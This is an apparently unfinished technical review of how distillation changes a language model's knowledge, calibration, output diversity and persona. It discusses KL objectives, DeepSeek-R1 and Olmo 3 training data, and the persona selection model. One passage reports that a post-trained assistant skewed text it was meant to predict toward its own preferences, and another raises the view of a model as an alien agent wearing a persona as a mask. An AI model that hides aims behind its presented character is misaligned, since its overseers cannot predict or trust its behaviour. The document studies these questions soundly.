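# What heavy distillation does to a language model's base knowledge, calibration and persona

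## What distillation is, and what a base model and a persona are

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists its main uses: moving a large model's abilities into a smaller one, merging several specialist models, and teaching behaviour that a model at first shows only with extra context in its prompt. Many reasoning models, which write out pages of working before they answer, learned to do this through distillation. Their developers sampled traces (complete outputs, including the working) from a stronger model and trained the student to reproduce them.

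The student learns to reproduce not only the solution in a trace but also its tone, typical length, way of addressing the reader and degree of confidence. This raises the worry that heavy distillation narrows what a model had learned from a very wide range of human writing and leaves it able to play only one character. Whether that happens depends partly on what the model could do beforehand.

### Base models as predictors of many authors

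A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers feed the model trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

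To predict text well, a language model needs to handle things like arithmetic and people's motives as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model that cannot multiply will predict the rest badly. To continue a forum thread, a model has to track what each participant wants, believes and sounds like. The paper also includes a short story completed by a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes a lukewarm reference. The plot makes sense only if the model keeps the two characters' knowledge and aims separate.

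Base predictive knowledge means everything a base model can draw on to predict text: facts, styles, kinds of author, and how likely each continuation is. Suppose a text contains the question "What cures a cold?" A base model's training data included text by doctors, grandmothers and supplement sellers, and the model spreads its probability over their answers according to who seems to be writing. A model that always answers as the doctor may retain the same facts but have lost the ability to predict what the others would write.

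The best-known early account of base models along these lines is the essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus. AI safety theory at the time mostly pictured an advanced AI as one agent with one goal, which did not fit GPT-3, then the leading language model. The essay distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear in its text. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern people without sharing their aims. From this janus concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence up to its own, and called this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". The essay describes models trained purely on prediction. Today's assistants have had much more training since that stage, and how much of the description still applies to them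 is disputed.

### The persona selection model

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it can include several methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce given responses token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the model on judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward.

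None of this is strictly necessary to get an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant into a base model's prompt, and the model continued in the same style. It was predicting a document in which an assistant was a character. The persona selection model is the hypothesis that language models still work this way after post-training. A persona here is a character that a model plays, with its traits, manner and values. The Assistant is one of the many personas that pretraining made available.

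*The Persona Selection Model* formally describes training as a kind of inference. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about these hypotheses. If an example pairs a prompt x with a response y, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and those that predict a different response lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance influence which version of the Assistant appears in a given conversation. One can predict the model's behaviour by asking what that character would do.

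The persona account explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. On this account, the old bird names were evidence of when the speaker lived. The explanation is persuasive, but the result came before the theory was formally stated, and fitting a known result is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting a new one.

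If this account is right, several hundred thousand traces from one teacher all serve as evidence about one character. The student's default behaviour (what it does when the prompt names no role, view or style) should therefore settle firmly on something like the teacher's. A model with a very strong default may still be able to take on other characters when asked, or it may have lost that ability. Either case could loosely be called "one fixed persona", but the two need different remedies.

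The evidence is mixed on what ordinary post-training does to the rest of the repertoire. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the line as if it came from a computer file, much as a base model would. A test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed the other way. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and had the model complete the user's sentence. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many variants of the test, the base version of the same model gave each side about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had influenced text that someone else was supposed to be writing, as one would expect if post-training can distort prediction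 in general.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. At one end of their range, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, and knowing the character would not be enough to predict what the system does. They expect heavier post-training to make models less like their base versions. However, post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they saw no sign that year that the persona account was getting worse at predicting behaviour. They also cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training teaches anything fundamentally new. Models in one study struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while small models in another seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

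### Four kinds of distillation

Distillation methods differ in where the student's training text comes from, how much of the teacher's prediction the student receives, and what the student had already learned. Four combinations matter most here.

Logit distillation from scratch is closest to the original idea. The student begins with random parameters and no knowledge. Developers take a body of text, run the teacher over it, and record at each position the teacher's probability for every possible next token. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes these probabilities.) They then train the student to give the same probabilities. If q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) the student's, Song and Zheng write the loss at each position as

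−Σ q(a) log π(a),

summed over the whole vocabulary. With the teacher fixed, lowering this sum is equivalent to lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Say the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.07. The student learns both numbers, and so learns that Sydney is the likely mistake. Everything it will ever know comes from the training text and from the teacher's probabilities on that text. A better teacher does not always help. Song and Zheng report experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which, for a student of fixed size and training budget, improvements in the teacher at first helped and eventually made the student worse.

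Sequence distillation produced most of the distilled reasoning models that later sections discuss. It usually starts from a pretrained student. Developers collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, discard the answers they do not want, and run SFT on the rest. They need only the teacher's text, so the method works even when only the teacher's developer can see its probabilities. But the student is then trained towards a single token at each position, without the probabilities the teacher gave the alternatives. A trace that names Canberra, for example, does not show how likely the teacher was to say Sydney. Sampling many answers to the same prompt would roughly recover the teacher's proportions, but keeping only the correct answers would remove them again.

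In this case the traces add to what the student learned in its own pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things they can add, reasoning patterns and domain knowledge. A trace may show the student how to check its work on a problem it already had the knowledge to solve, or it may contain a theorem that was new to the student. A higher test score does not show which of these happened. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, says that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trails the similar-sized Qwen 3 8B on knowledge tests. The report attributes this mainly to Qwen's distillation from a much larger model, which is a conjecture because no experiment isolated the cause. The gap also varies by test. The Olmo model scored 77.8 against Qwen's 85.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice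 exam, but 23.7 against 24.3 on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about particular people, places and works.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. A common version scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. This is meant to give the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get when trained only on the teacher's text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in.

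In on-policy distillation, the student's knowledge is largely what it had beforehand, because its own attempts determine what it is trained on. Song and Zheng point out that when the teacher scores only the tokens the student chose, the student gets little direct correction toward good alternatives to which it gives almost no probability. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the method succeeds only if the two models have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher has capabilities that the student has not already met in training.

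Self-distillation uses two copies of the same model instead of a separate teacher. One copy gets extra information, such as the correct solution, a demonstration or feedback on a failed attempt. The other gets only the question, as it will in use, and learns to match the first copy's predictions. The only new knowledge comes from the extra information. A simpler, related method has a model answer questions many times and trains it on its correct answers, so the only outside information is which answers were correct. When Kim and colleagues tried this on a small mathematics model, its accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points on the training questions and by 0.8 points, from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent, on new ones.

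Developers freely combine these methods. Self-distillation is often also on-policy, and developers can train an already pretrained student to match a teacher's full probabilities. Findings about "distillation" should therefore be labeled with the kind they concern. In particular, distillation can erode base knowledge only in a student that already had some.

### How much distillation is heavy

"Heavy" distillation has no agreed definition. It can mean that a model was trained on many traces, that it relied on only one or two teachers, or that distillation made up a large share of its total training. A model can be heavily distilled in one of these senses but not another.

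The best-known distilled reasoning models are the six that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside its own large reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the training set had 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning traces from an intermediate version of the large model, for which the developers sampled several responses per prompt and kept only correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, and came partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model. The students went through the set two or three times. Multiplying the published averages gives about 4.3 billion tokens per pass, of which about 92 per cent are mathematics and code. General material makes up about 6 per cent of the tokens but 22 per cent of the samples, so the share of ordinary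 conversation these students saw depends on which is counted.

The DeepSeek students also had different starting points. Two began as Qwen models specialised for mathematics, three as general base models, and the largest as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained as an assistant. Finding out what distillation changed therefore requires comparing each student with its own starting model.

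Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning branch of the Olmo family, used nearly three times as many examples, with 2,268,468 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2,253,916 for the 32-billion one. Most of the traces came from two teachers. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, generated much of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the chat and safety responses. The prompts are less varied than the totals suggest, because the largest mathematics set repeats its problems up to 16 times with different solutions. The SFT stage used about 45 billion tokens, roughly 1 per cent of the 6.05 trillion used to train the 7-billion-parameter base model. For a student trained from scratch by logit distillation, the share would be 100 per cent.

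Training that comes late and pushes consistently in one direction may have more effect than its low share of the total suggests. The Olmo developers evidently thought the model could pick up some of its teachers' identity. They removed examples that mentioned other model developers, along with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity. After SFT, the model went through DPO, which used responses from a third model, Qwen 3 32B, as the preferred examples, and then RLVR. The finished Olmo 3 Think is therefore a less pure case of distillation than its SFT checkpoint. *Olmo 3* gives results for both.

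### Four claims and how to test them

The worry that distillation narrows a model combines four claims: that the student loses knowledge, that it loses calibration, that its outputs become less diverse, and that it becomes fixed in one persona. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Loss of knowledge is the most direct to test. Researchers ask a model the same thousands of factual questions before and after distillation, such as which city hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics, and count the correct answers. A lower score may overstate the loss, because a student can retain a fact but fail to produce it in the test's format. Asking each question in several ways, or measuring the probability the model gives to "Melbourne", helps to detect such facts.

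A single attempt is a poor guide to what a model can do on problems that take reasoning, so researchers also use pass@k, or coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k tries. If p is 1 per cent and k is 256, that chance is 92 per cent. Kim and colleagues use 256 samples per question. If all of them fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 1.2 per cent.

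Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test of two problems, a model might solve one 50 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time before training. If it then solves the easier problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the harder one, its average accuracy rises from 27.5 to 45 per cent, while its pass@100 falls from over 99 per cent to 50.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers can take confidence from the probability the model assigns to its answer, or ask the model to state it in words. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted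 by the number of answers in each band. A perfect score is zero. Calibration is largely independent of knowledge. A model with no relevant knowledge can still be perfectly calibrated if it guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions and reports 25 per cent confidence every time.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, in wording or in meaning. One simple test is to ask a model 50 times for the first line of a short story and count the different openings. All 50 lines might be worded differently but still describe a lighthouse keeper, so wording can vary more than meaning. Lower diversity can be an improvement, as when a model that used to give several answers to 347 × 28 now gives only the correct one. It is a loss when many answers are acceptable or the prompt asks for a range of them.

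Testing the fourth claim, about persona, requires measuring both default behaviour and in-context steerability. Default behaviour is the character a model shows when nobody asks for one. In-context steerability is how faithfully it takes on a role, a view or a distribution of answers given in the prompt. A researcher might test steerability by having a model answer an opinion poll as a thousand different voters and comparing the split of answers with the real poll's. Persona can also be measured inside the network. *The Assistant Axis*, for example, tracks how far a model is operating in its default Assistant mode.

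Steerability matters in practice because prompting is the easiest way to change a model's character. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks prompting below both adjusting the model's internal activity and further training, in effort and in effect. The chapter's sample prompt has a model summarise a month's work "as a burnt out employee". If a distilled model still answers in its usual cheerful bullet points, prompting no longer works for that role, and changing its character will require one of the other methods. If it writes a convincingly weary email, its sameness in ordinary use is only a default that prompting can override.

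## What the training objectives predict

A training objective, or loss, is a number that a model is trained to minimise. The predictions that minimise it show what distillation would do to a student that learned its training data perfectly. No real student does, but calculating these predictions helps distinguish between the narrowing a student copies from its teacher and the narrowing the method adds.

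### Four answers to one question

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D. A base model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A teacher that has already had post-training gives them 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For probabilities p(a) it equals

−Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

in bits. Raising 2 to this power gives the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would have the same entropy. The base model has 1.85 bits, or about 3.6 effective answers, and the teacher has 0.78 bits, or about 1.7.

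What the student learns depends on how much of the teacher's distribution reaches it:

| Training data | A | B | C | D | Bits | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 3.6 |
| Teacher's full probabilities | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| Many random samples | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| Random samples at temperature 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
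| Teacher's top answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct samples only, if A and C are correct | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Correct samples only, if B is correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, the loss −Σ q(a) log π(a) is smallest when the student's π equals the teacher's q. Training on many random samples gives the same result on average, because about 85 per cent of them are A and about 10 per cent are B. But there is a 37 per cent chance that D never appears in 100 samples, and a 52 per cent chance that four samples are all A. If developers keep only a few traces per prompt, the teacher's spread of answers survives only if the student pools what it learns from similar questions instead of memorising each one.

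Training only on the teacher's most likely answer removes the spread in its answers. Filtering for correctness removes the wrong answers and scales up the share of the correct ones. If the teacher gives the only correct answer one time in ten, the student learns to give it every time. Filtering can therefore make a student more accurate than its teacher, but it also removes the evidence that the question was hard.

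Filtering changes the mix of questions too. If the teacher attempts each question four times, a question it gets right 85 per cent of the time almost always yields at least one usable trace, while one it gets right 10 per cent of the time does so in only 34 per cent of cases. DeepSeek filtered its roughly 600,000 reasoning traces for correctness, so its students saw relatively few of the problems the teacher usually failed.

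Even if the student in this example copies the teacher perfectly, it goes from 3.6 effective answers to 1.7. All of that narrowing comes from the teacher rather than the training loss. Comparing the student only with the teacher would show that the copy was faithful, but not what the student had lost since pretraining. For a question like "What cures a cold?", B, C and D may be the answers that other kinds of author would have given.

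### Trading coverage for precision

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before sampling. The sampling program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At 1.0 nothing changes, and below 1.0 likely answers become more likely.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, argue that a selective teacher of this kind helps a small student by letting it ignore part of the data. They measure precision as the average log-probability of the student's outputs under the true distribution, so it is high when the student produces only likely outputs. They measure recall, or coverage, as the average log-probability of samples from the true distribution under the student, so it is low when the student neglects outputs that do occur.

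The simplest demonstration uses points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, and the student can represent only one. When the student trains directly on the data, its one cluster is centred in the empty space between the true clusters, with a precision of −20.26 and a recall of −2.64. When it trains on samples from a highly selective teacher, it fits one region closely and misses the rest. Precision rises to −0.70 and recall falls to −42.45.

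Cha and Cho then repeated the exercise with small language models. They treated the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 as the true distribution, trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million sequences sampled from it, and trained 135-million-parameter students from scratch on the teacher's samples. The student trained on samples drawn at temperature 0.8 had a precision of −0.79 and a recall of −4.35. The student trained on samples drawn at temperature 1.0 had a precision of −4.52 and a recall of −4.05. A student trained directly on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's text had a precision of −5.60 and a recall of −4.01.

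Random sampling at temperature 1.0 therefore reduced coverage very little, as expected from the four-answer example. Sampling at 0.8 reduced it by about 0.33, far less than the loss on the plane. The gain in precision is harder to interpret, because a model that kept repeating one very likely sentence would also score well. Because the students began with random parameters, the experiment shows what a student fails to learn from a selective teacher but doesn't test what a pretrained student would forget.

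### Forward and reverse KL

A student that cannot match its teacher exactly has to get something wrong, and the choice of loss affects what. Forward KL weights each mismatch by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's:

forward KL = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / π(a)]

reverse KL = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / q(a)]

SFT on randomly sampled traces minimises forward KL, on average. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL.

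Take a teacher that is torn between two answers, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. One student is peaked, at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Another is flat, at 0.25 for each answer. The mismatches, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), are:

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Flat | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The flat student has the lower forward KL, and the peaked student has the lower reverse KL. The peaked student's forward KL is high because it gives only 0.01 to an answer that the teacher gives 0.49. That answer adds 0.49 × log 49, or 1.91 nats, which the other terms partly offset. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability, here 0.01, so missing the answer barely changes the total. The flat student's reverse KL is high because it puts half its probability on two answers to which the teacher gives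 very low probability. This is why researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

A student that copied the teacher exactly would score zero under both losses, so neither of these students is the best possible. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that both losses have this same optimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a student with enough capacity and training to reach it, which is rare when the student is much smaller than the teacher.

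Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, worked out what happens to a student that falls short. Under forward KL, once training has converged,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

with each term averaged over the training contexts. If the teacher's entropy is 0.50 nats and a mismatch of 0.10 remains, the student's entropy is 0.60. A student that cannot keep up with its teacher becomes less certain than the teacher. Reverse KL has no equivalent rule. In simulations with a very simple model it usually lowered entropy, but it raised it when the teacher was too hard to imitate.

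To separate the effects of loss and text source in on-policy distillation, Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics with each combination of the two. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Having the student write the text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the choice of KL. On-policy distillation thus narrows a student mainly because developers usually pair it with reverse KL. For the traces used in sequence distillation, the theory predicts no narrowing beyond what is already present in the teacher and the selection of samples.

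The two losses also differ in how strongly they correct a student. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the push that each gives to an answer's logit. Under forward KL, the push is the teacher's probability minus the student's, or 0.48 for the answer to which the peaked student gives a probability of 0.01. Under reverse KL, the push has the student's probability as a factor, so it is only about 0.045. If the student gave that answer 0.001 instead, the forward push would stay near 0.49 and the reverse push would fall to about 0.007. A student trained with reverse KL therefore has little chance of learning an answer to which it gives almost no probability.

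The common version of on-policy distillation, which scores only the sampled token, also gives a weak training signal where the student is already confident. The signal shrinks in proportion to one minus the student's probability for the token. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.80, the signal is only about 0.002, despite a gap of 0.19. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the tokens in its main experiment had a student probability above 0.9, and that these supplied 2.4 per cent of the total training signal. Replacing the shrinking term with the plain difference in probability raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 44.4 to 51.8, so the neglected corrections evidently contained useful information. The same weakness would make overconfidence slow to correct, since overconfident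 tokens have a high student probability.

Reverse KL remains popular because it often gives better accuracy. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that students trained with reverse KL scored higher than forward-KL students throughout distillation, but that their entropy fell close to zero in the longest runs. This hurt later reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to choose between. One reverse-KL student began this stage at about 45 per cent on a mathematics test and fell to about 36, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40 to 45.

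Forward KL did better than reverse KL from the start at predicting text in general. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the two objectives on a 546-million-parameter student distilled from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher. The student's loss on real text was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, so the reverse-KL student gave the actual next token about a quarter less probability, as a geometric average. Loss on real text is close to a direct measure of base predictive knowledge, though this student learned everything through distillation.

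### Using both losses

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a remedy that uses each loss where it works best. The researchers first compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation. Prediction entropy was at least 1.0 at 18.5 per cent of the teacher's tokens and 6.8 per cent of the student's. High-entropy tokens often mark points where a solution could proceed in several ways.

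They also trained a toy student on a fixed teacher distribution with five peaks. The student's most probable answer changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was confident and about 84 times when the teacher was uncertain. The reverse-KL signal was therefore unstable, as well as narrowing the student's distribution.

The remedy keeps reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. To save computation, the added term covers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. On six mathematics tests, pass@8 rose by 1.37 percentage points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.39 for one with 1.7 billion and 5.05 for one with 4 billion. The students gained variety, and their average accuracy also rose by between 1 and 2 points.

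If the threshold is in nats, the usual unit in training code, a teacher evenly split between two answers falls below it, with an entropy of 0.69. The method would then protect choices among three or more good continuations better than a choice between two. It also cannot restore any spread in its predictions that the teacher lost in its own post-training.

### Why prediction should produce calibration

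A spread of answers is a useful measure of confidence only if it matches how often the answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models often have this property without being trained for it.

They measure confidence by asking a model the same question 50 times and grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the correct answer. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 70 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent.

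Suppose instead that the model is right only 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. An easy way to lower its cross-entropy loss is to shift probability away from the largest group on these questions until its confidence is 60 per cent, which reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based on its confidence, can reduce its loss.

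Concluding that real models are calibrated takes two further steps, and neither is fully proven. The first assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The second specifies when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first words, before it has answered. It can do this only if the distribution of its answers can be predicted from the question alone, which doesn't require identifying the correct answer.

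This leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training with RLHF, DPO or RLVR can break calibration, because those methods do not minimise cross-entropy on the correct answer. Written reasoning can also break it, because a model usually cannot predict its answer before it has written out the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the SFT version stayed fairly well calibrated and the version with added DPO did not. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it was often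 only slightly more common than the next one.

Calibration is always relative to the answers in the training data. In distillation the teacher supplies those answers, so the theorem implies that minimising the loss should make the student a calibrated predictor of its teacher, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Whether the student is calibrated about the truth depends on the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on each of 100 questions, and that answer is correct for 60 of them. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has 85 per cent confidence and 60 per cent accuracy, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points even though its loss is already as low as it can be.

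Filtering for correctness leaves only true answers, but the student can still become overconfident because filtering also removes the questions the teacher gets wrong. Suppose the teacher always gives the same answer to each question and is right on 60 out of 100. Filtering leaves those 60. A student that learns to give the teacher's answers with complete confidence is perfectly calibrated on its training set and overconfident by 40 points on the full 100.

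These inferences apply to a student that answers directly. A distilled reasoning model writes pages of working first, and the theory does not guarantee even that such a model will predict the teacher's final answer.

### A teacher that sees the answer

Self-distillation raises a different problem, because the teacher has information that the student will never have when it is used. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) state three propositions about this problem in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

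The paper's first proposition is about confidence. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it also sees extra information z. If z helps predict success, no rule based on x alone can reproduce μ_T, and the best estimate by squared error is μ(x). Suppose a question has two equally likely hints, one giving a 70 per cent chance of success and the other 10 per cent. A student that sees neither hint should report 40 per cent, while the teacher's confidence is either 70 or 10 per cent, depending on the hint.

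The second proposition is that seeing z reduces uncertainty (entropy) about the solution, on average, by exactly the mutual information between the two. The teacher's distribution is therefore narrower than one based on the question alone. Zhang and colleagues add that reverse KL forces the student's distribution to become equally narrow, which they call entropy collapse.

The third proposition is that selecting helpful information produces optimism. In the example, a teacher shown only the better hint has a 70 per cent chance of success, while the student's chance is still 40 per cent. A student that copies the teacher's confidence will therefore be overconfident by 30 points. This is consistent with the first proposition, because the hints average out to the student's own 40 per cent only when both kinds are included, whereas successful demonstrations are a selected sample. The paper's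 training experiments also found overconfidence.

The claim about entropy collapse is the weakest of the three. A standard identity implies that the teacher is narrower, but not that the student must become narrower too. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, derive the best distribution for a student that has to match several such teachers at once. It is the average of the teachers' distributions under forward KL, and their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, under reverse KL. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the forward-KL average is at least as spread out as the teachers are on average.

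The geometric mean can be even wider than the ordinary average. Suppose one hint leads the teacher to probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 for three answers, and another leads it to 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. Each distribution has about 1.4 effective answers, and their ordinary average has 2.5. Their geometric mean is about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, which has almost 3, so a student at the optimum is less certain than its teacher under either loss. If the hints led instead to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and to 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, the geometric mean would be about 0.11, 0.78 and 0.11, which is slightly narrower than either teacher distribution. Only forward KL therefore guarantees that a student at the optimum will be no more certain than the teacher is on average across hints.

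Collapse is more plausible when every hint for a question points to the same answer. The student can then match the narrow teacher by memorising that answer, and its certainty on the training question is justified. But it may carry that certainty over to new questions without the knowledge that supported it.

Repeated self-distillation can also cause collapse in another way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) considers a teacher that sees one of the student's own correct solutions. Suppose there are two correct solutions and the student writes the first twice as often. Ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gives both the same reward, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1. In self-distillation, the teacher also sees the first solution twice as often. If seeing a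 solution doubles its probability and halves the other's, the paper's formula without the penalty gives a new ratio of about 3.2 to 1, and the next teacher starts from that wider gap.

Zucchet and Linderman observed such a collapse when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on chemistry questions with reverse KL. The collapse also occurred when they updated the teacher along with the student at every step. A more balanced loss and a slowly changing teacher prevented it.

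None of these three propositions applies directly to a separate teacher that sees only the same prompt as the student. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) notes that this setup doesn't have the unavoidable mismatch caused by hidden information. However, ordinary sequence distillation can still produce the optimism in the third proposition, because keeping only correct traces also selects for success. A larger teacher may also be confident because of facts the student never learned, which could make the student similarly optimistic on new questions.

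### Training prompts and other text

All these results describe predictions on the training data or very similar data. This is a condition of the semantic calibration theory, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect the theory to cover, for example, TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

Zucchet and Linderman show that such a guarantee can fail after fine-tuning. Their rule for forward KL implies that a converged model's entropy should equal its cross-entropy loss, so that its average uncertainty matches its average error. They checked this on OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models. After pretraining, entropy and loss nearly matched on pretraining text. After SFT, they matched on the fine-tuning data but no longer on pretraining text, because the new loss did nothing to maintain the match there.

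The loss also does not constrain the student's persona outside the training prompts. If the traces cover only mathematics, the loss is the same whether or not the student can still write a grandmother's cold remedy. Two students could fit the traces equally well even if one adopted the teacher's manner only for mathematics and the other adopted it everywhere. Each student uses the same parameters for mathematics and other prompts, and only experiments can show how much training on mathematics changes its other responses.

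## Output diversity measured at each stage of training

The developers of Olmo 3 published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the end of each training stage, so outsiders can measure what each stage did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, short stories and questions on which people's values differ. All 13 have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model.

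### Three routes from one base model

Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lineages. Think is the heavily distilled one, with SFT on traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR. Instruct is meant to answer without written reasoning. Its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of the base model and uses about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and RLVR follow. The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

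For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They deleted Think's written reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only final answers.

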